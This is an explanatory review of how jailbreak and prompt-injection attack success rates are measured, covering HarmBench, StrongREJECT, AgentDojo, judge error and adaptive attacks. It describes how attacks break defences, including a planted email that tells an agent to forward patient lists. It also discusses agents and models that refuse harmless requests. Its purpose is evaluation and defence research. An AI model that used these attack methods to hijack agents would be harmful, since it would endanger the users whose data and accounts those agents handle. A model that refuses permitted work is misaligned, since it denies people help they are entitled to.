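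Attack success rates can depend on details that look unimportant, such as the maximum length of a response. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing this limit could change success rates by up to 30% when a phrase-matching rule judged the responses. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens for their own benchmark.

When an attack comes in several versions, its success rate depends on how the results are combined. Suppose a tester tries two versions on the same ten requests. One works on four requests and the other on six, with one request in common. The better version has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who can use either version succeeds on 90% of the requests. Researchers have called both numbers "Top-1". The difference can be large in practice. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried 37 attacks on GPT-4o and scored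 the responses from 0 to 1. The best single attack averaged 0.74, while choosing the best attack for each request averaged 0.95.

### Rates that estimate different quantities

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates meaningfully. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate comparable quantities. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

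An evaluator needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, to define the attack success rate being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model specifies what counts as real success, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. The true success rate is the chance of real success, under those conditions, on a request drawn from that population. A benchmark's rate only estimates it, much as a poll estimates the result of an election.

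The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' work is a 2023 paper that reported attack success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one, both on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick one, and ran the judge on only that one. This is close to counting an attack as successful if any of the 392 responses succeeded. For the older method, they collected a single response to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

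If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which method is more effective. Giving both methods 392 attempts and counting any success would be a fairer test.

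The effect of extra attempts also depends on how the chances are spread over the requests, as two invented systems show.

| Attempts per request | System A: every request has a 1% chance per attempt | System B: one request in ten always succeeds, the others never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 10% |

With one attempt, system A looks ten times as safe as system B. With 100, it looks much less safe.

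Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated part of the 2023 experiment. As they raised the temperature, making responses more random, the single-response success rate on Llama 2 13B stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose because fewer requests had almost no chance of success. This explanation fits the smaller Llama 2 7B less well, since its single-response rate also rose more clearly.

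Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether sophisticated attacks do better than repeating the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks on 160 requests, giving each attack about 50 attempts but the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature, and the judge counted at least one success for 83% of requests. The best attack in the original comparison had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack needs to beat repetition before it is called effective.

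The figure of 0.83 probably overstates how often the model gave harmful help. The judge was a classifier from the 2023 paper. Nguyen and colleagues used that paper's classifier in a similar test, with 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered requests. It counted a success for 80% of requests, compared with 50% for their language-model judge and about 42% in an informal manual review. Phrase matching gave 100%, partly because it counts incoherent text as a success if it contains no refusal. Even 42% is well above the result with one response per request, when all three automated judges counted no successes, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time.

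The number of attempts can also affect which attack looks better. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 64% for one attack and 32% for another. After they limited both to five responses per request, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. They had also reorganised the search for one of the attacks, so the limit alone may not explain the reversal.

The appropriate number of attempts depends on the claim being made. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could reasonably report the attack success rate for a few attempts. If anyone can download the model and query it without limit, the rate for hundreds of attempts is more relevant.

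### Requests that break no policy

Two attack success rates can estimate comparable quantities and still measure them poorly, for instance because the "harmful" requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies forbid. Without any attack, success rates ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across the models, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in certain categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not violate the policies on any reasonable reading, such as a question about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works.

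They examined the ten requests about political activities in detail, using the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, might break it for seven, and would not break it for two. Several requests ask whether the model can write campaign material, so a model can answer "yes" without writing any. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, at a rate above 0.80.

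Harmless requests in a benchmark keep a well-behaved model's attack success rate above zero. If 30% of the requests are harmless and a model refuses only the other 70%, a judge that counts every answer as a success gives it a rate of 30%. The developer can then lower the rate only by making the model refuse harmless requests. The detailed audit covers only one category, so we can't infer from it what share of the whole set is harmless.

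Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison would be more meaningful if both sets were sampled from real users' requests.

Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness counts 24 times. For their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, they selected 313 distinct requests that the major models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Choosing requests that people can answer this way makes responses easier to score and safer to publish, but it also means the benchmark contains few requests for the hard-to-find knowledge that would worry a government most.

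### How HarmBench and StrongREJECT score answers

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. An attack succeeds if the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to. Code that doesn't work can still count as a success, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. For most behaviours, they classify responses with a version of Llama 2 13B that they trained for this task. For copyrighted text, a separate program checks whether the response contains the text.

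StrongREJECT is meant to measure how useful a response would be to the attacker. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with a 2 for specificity and a 4 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. Willing nonsense gets 0, the same as a refusal.

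HarmBench therefore suits claims about whether a model's refusals hold up, while StrongREJECT suits claims about how much help an attacker gets. An incompetent model with no safeguards could do badly on HarmBench but look safe on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT also doesn't establish that the help is real, since a convincing answer can be wrong.

Souly and colleagues emphasized usefulness because they had tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They then applied 37 attacks to harmless exam questions and found that the attacks best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's scores the most. A judge that checks only for refusals would miss this drop in answer quality.

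Researchers checked the automated judges by having five people label each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.484 too high on average, compared with 0.013 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.012 for StrongREJECT's main version. HarmBench and StrongREJECT also ranked attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.85, while phrase matching had a correlation of −0.39. These results are good evidence that the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges work on the models and attacks of early 2024.

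### How judge errors change the rate

Let a be the true success rate when the tester collects one response per request. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of the responses and failures make up 1 − a, so the expected attack success rate is

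E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If a is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the shares of successful and failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. This equals a for every value of a only if the judge is perfect. When real successes are rare, most of the counted successes can be false. With a = 2%, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the expected measured rate is 11.6%, and about five in six of the counted successes are false.

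The formula also shows why using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge's false positive and false negative rates differ between the systems, as the table shows.

| Per 100 responses | System C | System D |
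|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 45 (TPR 0.90) | 38 (TPR 0.76) |
| Failures that the judge counts | 15 (FPR 0.30) | 8 (FPR 0.16) |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Systems C and D are equally safe, and the judge makes 20 mistakes on each. Most of its mistakes on C count failed attacks as successes, while most on D count successful attacks as failures, so D looks safer and a buyer would choose it.

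Judge errors can distort comparisons between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful help but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

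### Correcting for judge error

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system C this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, and for system D (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978. In practice, the evaluator estimates TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With n test responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

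[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose an evaluator tests system C on 300 requests and has people label 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected rate is 50%, but its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63%. Many published differences between models would be too small to detect with an interval that wide. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small batch first, then adding more successes or failures, depending on which contributes more to the uncertainty.

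The correction fails when the error rates come from the wrong system. Applying system C's rates to system D would give (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60 = 27%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 46%. The apparent gap between C and D, which are equally safe, would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this kind of bias grows as TPR − FPR shrinks. On biology questions, the same judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

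Those were exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR separately for every model before trusting a corrected comparison. People then have to label responses from each model, which gives up much of the saving from an automated judge. When TPR − FPR is close to zero, labelling more responses helps only slowly, and it makes more sense to get a better judge.

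The correction above also assumes one response per request. If a judge mislabels 1% of failed responses as successes, independently each time, then 100 failed responses to a request have a 63% chance of including at least one false success. The evaluator therefore has to validate the whole procedure, including how it selects one response from many.

### Judges on new models and styles

HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's judges did well in 2024, but models now write differently and attacks have changed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style alone by having a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of those labels. HarmBench's classifier missed six of the 50 harmful responses (12%) in their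 original form and 18 (36%) when they were rewritten as stories. Another judge, LLaMA Guard 3, wrongly flagged more of the harmless responses, with its false positive rate rising from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than it is with one judge and more dangerous than it is with another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels for responses from four newer open-weight models under five kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A panel of judges would not have solved the problem, because on some requests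 the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

The errors inflated some attacks' success rates more than others. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate relied on a very large number of attempts. It fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. This simpler correction removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones the judge missed. For system C it would give 0.60 × 45/60 = 0.45, which is below the true rate of 0.50.

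In the audit, people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit this reading.) The audit is poor evidence about judges' overall accuracy because it leaves out ordinary refusals, which judges usually get right. For example, a judge that handles 900 clear refusals correctly and is right about 55 of 100 flagged responses has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. The audit is much better evidence about the attack success rate, because the counted successes come from the flagged responses.

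Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. On 400 labelled responses that included refusals, HarmBench's classifier was 88.3% accurate, StrongREJECT's scoring instructions 89.5%, and a newer judge called JADES 92.3%. JADES and StrongREJECT also ranked first and second on 330 responses without refusals, at 95.2% and 93.0%. The responses came from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and JADES's developers had built the 400-response dataset.

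The samples explain at least part of the disagreement. Mu didn't choose responses based on another judge's flags, and also used a newer language model to apply StrongREJECT's instructions. The better judges seem reliable enough for a rough comparison of older models, but they may be less accurate on a new model or an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

High accuracy can also hide poor individual judgements. In the set without refusals, 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, and the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 85.5% accurate. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 successes, 30 of which were false, and missed 18 real ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the measured success rate would have been 26% when the true rate was 22%, but they might not cancel on another system.

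Changing the judge may affect rankings of models less than rankings of attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models and Llama 2 the least with every judge, even though the average attack success rate ranged across judges from 28% to 87% for Vicuna and from 10% to 45% for Llama 2. As with the network designs tested on ImageNot, models that differ this much are easier to rank than closely matched ones.

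### What to report beside the rate

To support a claim that a model resists jailbreaks, evaluators need to report the success rate at several numbers of attempts, such as one, ten and 100, with unaltered requests as a baseline under the same conditions. These results would show whether the model resembles system A or system B. Evaluators should also report computing time, because attacks that use the same number of attempts can differ greatly in the computing time they need. Mazeika and colleagues report that one attack needed 20 minutes on a powerful processor to prepare a single test case.

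The evaluator should also publish the judge's true and false positive rates for each model and each attack, based on a human-labelled sample. The sample has to include responses the judge counted as failures, because those it counted as successes can't show how many successes it missed. If that is too expensive, people can at least check the counted successes, which gives the judge's precision.

Severity needs to be measured separately, because a 5% attack success rate could consist of rude jokes or of instructions for a weapon. StrongREJECT's score doesn't distinguish them, because a rude joke can be as specific and convincing as weapon instructions. It is also useful to check whether the model adds anything to what an attacker could find alone. One of HarmBench's creators spent ten minutes searching online for each of 20 requests from several sets. The search was enough for 50% of the AdvBench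 requests and for none of the HarmBench requests that come with detailed background information. Even a careful severity score for a fixed set of attacks doesn't show what happens when attackers adapt to a defence, or when the model is an agent that can act on a harmful request.

Finally, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks, and one strong attack succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. They checked whether the model was still useful with a general conversation test, on which it scored 6.0 and a comparable model scored 6.5. That test would reveal a large loss of ability, but it isn't designed to detect refusals of innocent questions that sound dangerous. To measure those refusals, an evaluator needs a set of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and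 should report how many the model refuses. The set could start with the questions about adult websites and political campaigns that broke no policy.

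## Security scores for AI agents exposed to prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Suppose the clinic replaces its email sorter with an agent that can also book appointments and send messages. A stranger could send an email containing an instruction to forward the day's patient list. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so the agent cannot reliably tell that this instruction is only part of an email.

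Agent benchmarks measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed. Several defences bring the success rate to zero or close to it on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, but many of them failed once researchers adapted the attacks to them. The defences that held up best limit what the agent may do, and most of them make it less useful.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments, each with its own tools and made-up data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and places the attacker's text in data the agent will read during the user task.

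| Environment | User tasks | Pairings in the first version | Pairings in the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 629 | 949 |

All the growth came from Workspace, which now supplies 59% of the pairings. This affects any score that pools them. If attacks never succeed in Workspace and succeed half the time elsewhere, the pooled success rate is 31% on the first version and 20% on the current one.

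After each AgentDojo run, a program checks the environment, for example to see whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Using programs avoids most of the judge errors that distort jailbreak scores, although the programs can contain mistakes too.

### Why one metric is not enough

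AgentDojo has three metrics. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no injection. The other two are measured over pairings of a user task with an injection. Utility under attack is the share of pairings in which the agent completes the user's task, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for an agent based on GPT-4o. The results in the MELON and CaMeL rows come from other researchers' publications.

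| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector that flags injected text | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| MELON, which re-runs the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted data | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
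| Sanitizer, which rewrites what the tools return | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, as does a model that refuses every request. One prompt injection detector cut attack success from 57.7% to 8.0%, but the agent then completed only half as many ordinary tasks. Even under attack, the agent completed more of its users' tasks without the detector. Utility under attack should also be reported separately, because an attacker who can hardly ever hijack an agent can still stop about half of its work, as happened with the MELON defence.

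The three numbers can be combined if one knows the share r of tasks that contain an injection:

completed tasks = (1 − r) × utility without attack + r × utility under attack

hijacked tasks = r × attack success rate

Suppose one task in 100 contains an injection. Over 10,000 tasks, the detector prevents about 50 hijackings, and the agent completes about 4,140 fewer tasks. The Sanitizer prevents about 58 hijackings, and the agent completes about 865 fewer tasks. The 865 figure is uncertain because the two utility figures behind it each have a margin of error of between five and six points. Whether losing that many tasks is acceptable depends on what a hijacked agent could do. A clinic might accept the loss to protect patient records, but someone whose agent only looks up train times probably would not.

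Papers also define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", so a hijacked run can't count as useful, and utility under attack and attack success can't add up to more than 100%. In the top row of the table they add up to 107.7%, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues evidently counted some runs as both useful and hijacked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a pairing the full score if any attack succeeds while the agent also finishes the user's task. An agent that always finishes the user's task and always obeys the attacker would score 0% under the original definition and 100% under this one.

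### Errors in the benchmarks

The Sanitizer is a language model that is given the user's request and removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not tune it to any benchmark, and it still reached zero attack success on AgentDojo with every model they tried. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too easy, and audited AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks.

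In several AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrote information the agent needed. One injection replaced the items and amounts on a bill the user wanted to pay, so no agent could have paid it correctly, however well it resisted the attack. Some of the checking programs were also too strict. One required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent failed if it sent the right summary plus an extra message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such problems, the undefended agent's utility under one attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, which means that about 11 points of what had appeared to be damage from the attack came from flaws in the benchmark.

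Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Some of the attacker's tools were also harmless, and the Sanitizer let requests for them through. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give this as the reason for its remaining attack success rate of 16.3%, although their abstract describes its security as perfect on all the benchmarks. The utility score was also flawed. It only checked whether the agent had called certain tools, so a Llama model got full marks by calling every available tool at every step.

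InjecAgent, the third benchmark, feeds the agent tool outputs written in advance, so it can't measure whether the agent completes a task. A detector cut attack success there from 8.3% to 3.1% on the basic attacks and from 3.8% to zero on the attacks labelled enhanced, but the benchmark couldn't show whether the agent's utility also fell. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a detector also cut attack success to zero, but the agent's utility without attack fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

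Bhagwatkar and colleagues stand to benefit from these findings, since they recommend their own corrected benchmarks and their own defence. But other researchers can check the errors they describe, and the change on Agent Security Bench is far too large to be noise.

### Zero rates from agents that don't act

For an attack to count, the agent has to attempt the attacker's task and also complete it:

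attack success rate = share of attacks the agent tries to carry out × share of those it completes

A weak agent that falls for 50% of attacks and completes the attacker's task in 20% of those cases has an attack success rate of 10%. A capable agent that falls for only 15% but completes the task in 90% of those cases has a rate of 13.5%, although it is much harder to fool. Debenedetti and colleagues saw this effect in 2024, when they found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

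*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% for a small model in the Workspace environment, with or without defences. The model read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. Even when asked directly, it could carry out only three of the six injected goals, so the other three could hardly have revealed a weakness. Because the rate was already zero without defences, the results in this environment could not be used to compare them.

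Attacks on a capable agent can also fail because the agent puts off acting. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The records showed that the agent often delayed financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under these instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded on 1.5% of pairings, and a pool of adaptive attacks succeeded on 97.6% of the banking pairings tested. The original result was therefore poor evidence that the agent could resist an injection.

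Hesitation protects a user who is available to answer the agent's questions, but that protection may disappear when an operator tells the agent to work overnight without asking. An evaluator can check for this problem by giving the agent each injected goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent doesn't carry out the request, testing it with that goal gives little evidence about prompt injection. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks also helps. When Zhang and colleagues included harmful actions with wrong or incomplete details, attack success rates for ordinary text rose by at most 5.4 points, so incompetence explains little of the low rates among the ten models they tested.

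### What changed when attacks adapted

AgentDojo argues that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, so it was designed to let researchers add new attacks. But most researchers kept using the ones that came with it.

An agent's security score can depend heavily on whether the attacks were developed for its model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack developed for this model succeeded in 81%. CAISI measured both rates on user tasks that the attackers hadn't worked with. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three test environments.

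Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests, attacks on most of the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. The rate against Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so the model can recognise it, rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. In a subset of scenarios where automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, the participants collectively succeeded every time.

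These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a detector's confidence score for whether their text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately left open how much effort that would take. They also followed each original paper's test procedure, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a much more limited attacker. The attacker learned only whether an attempt had worked, had six rounds of revision, and had to find one injection that worked across different users' requests. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini in three of AgentDojo's environments, with the results of Nasr and colleagues where they tested the same defence.

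| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% | above 90% |
| DataFilter (removes injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% | not tested |
| DRIFT (restricts and checks actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | not tested |

The last column comes from a different setup, so the attacker's resources don't explain the whole gap. Still, 28% was a very poor estimate of PIGuard's failure rate against a stronger attacker. The rate also depends on the model being defended. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defence, so a low rate in that test doesn't show that a defence works.

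Stronger attacks don't always need to adapt to the defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their Sanitizer in the Slack environment with attacks that escalated in three stages. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 30%. A second set of attacks written in advance accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that rise, and the other 17.5 required an attacker that learned from its failures. Against PromptArmor, a similar defence, the success rate reached 75.5%.

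### Defences that limit the agent's actions

Three of the ten defences held up well against AutoDojo: CaMeL, Progent and ROPE. Progent limits which tools the agent may use for a given request. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted data from steering sensitive actions. None of them has to recognise an injection, so rewording the attack helps much less. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke is of this kind, so the two studies are compatible.

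Four of the study's authors, including Ma, also built ROPE, so an outside test would be useful. However, two of the four had also helped build PIGuard, and they reported its failure prominently.

When there was no attack, CaMeL reduced utility more than any other defence on four of the five models. DRIFT, which restricts actions but also relies on a language model's judgement, reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven points, but their security still depends on correct rules. If a rule lets the clinic's agent send patient lists to any address, an attacker can have the lists sent to their own address without breaking the rule.

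Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked more often when the user left more to the agent. They sorted AgentDojo's requests into those that specify everything (changing an address to a given one), those that name the action but leave the details to a file (paying the bill in a document), and those that leave the action itself open (doing everything on an online to-do list). With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of open-action cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. Under AutoDojo, PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on open-action requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones.

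This makes sense, because a user who asks an agent to follow a to-do list has authorised it to take instructions from a document, and an attacker's instruction can look like another item on the list. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The percentages for open-action requests are all multiples of 1/24, so the group may contain as few as 24 cases, and those cases probably come from a handful of user tasks.

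Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% even for open-action requests. On many of these requests they allowed the agent only to read, which presumably also kept it from doing what was on the list. An overall utility score can hide this if most of the benchmark's requests are fully specified. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks in general for this in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, whose tasks require the agent to act on what it finds. None of the eight defences they tested on it combined trustworthy protection with high utility and speed.

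### Fixed and adaptive attacks on current models

Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on six models from 2025 and 2026. The fixed test used seven attacks on 130 pairings from all four environments. The adaptive test used every attack that two automated methods and seven expert attackers had found, on 42 to 45 banking pairings. In both tests, a pairing counted as broken if any attack worked.

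| Model, without added defences | Fixed attacks | Pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The model rankings on fixed and adaptive attacks have a correlation of 0.77, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the adaptive ones. It was nearly indistinguishable from the two best models on the fixed attacks and among the worst on the adaptive attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiku, because the automated methods targeted it directly, while Opus and GPT-5.5 faced only attacks reused from other models. Those two would probably have done somewhat worse if the same effort had gone into attacking them.

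Testing only with fixed attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues proposed showing untrusted text to the model as an image, since models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, this cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 90.0% to 49.2%, but pooled adaptive attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time. The defence worked much better on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 97.6% to 9.5%.

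If an evaluator includes the fixed attacks in the adaptive pool, then on the same cases

rate with fixed attacks ≤ rate with the best attacks found ≤ rate with the best possible attacks

A high success rate for fixed attacks is enough to reject a system, but a low rate doesn't show that a system is safe. For example, fixed attacks show, without an adaptive test, that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is unsafe to use unsupervised with a bank account. Fixed tests are most useful for quick comparisons that others can repeat, such as checking whether an update has made an agent easier to attack.

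An adaptive test can prove that a defence fails by finding one working attack. If the attackers find nothing, the result is evidence only about attackers with similar skill, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. Developers should therefore report the attackers' budget next to the rate. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the human part alone took 144 hours and cost about $20,000, a large sum for a small developer that a criminal hoping to empty bank accounts could easily spend.

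The inequality assumes that the evaluator keeps the old attacks in the pool. Ma and colleagues required every AutoDojo injection to differ from the ones it started with. In some cases AutoDojo's success rate was lower than that of the fixed attack, which a real attacker would have used instead.

### Widening the set of fixed attacks

Fixed tests can also cover more kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared nine benchmarks in November 2026. Most consisted mainly of attacks that are visible, arrive in one piece, take effect unconditionally and do not change the agent's memory. The paper describes attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, which gives 144 possible combinations of values for two properties, and the nine benchmarks together missed 19 of these.

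To see whether such gaps matter, they took 40 AgentDojo cases on which every system they tried had a 0% attack success rate. They made one variant of each case with a different combination of properties, without adapting it to any defence.

| System | Attack success on the variants | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 20% | not stated |
| No defence | 17.5% | not stated |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
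| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

With 40 cases, 17.5% means seven successful attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 32%. The experiment shows that the zeros don't extend to slightly different attacks, but it can't rank defences that differ by a few cases, and MELON differs from the undefended agent by only one. The difference in utility between PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector is large enough to take seriously, and attack success rates alone would not have revealed it.

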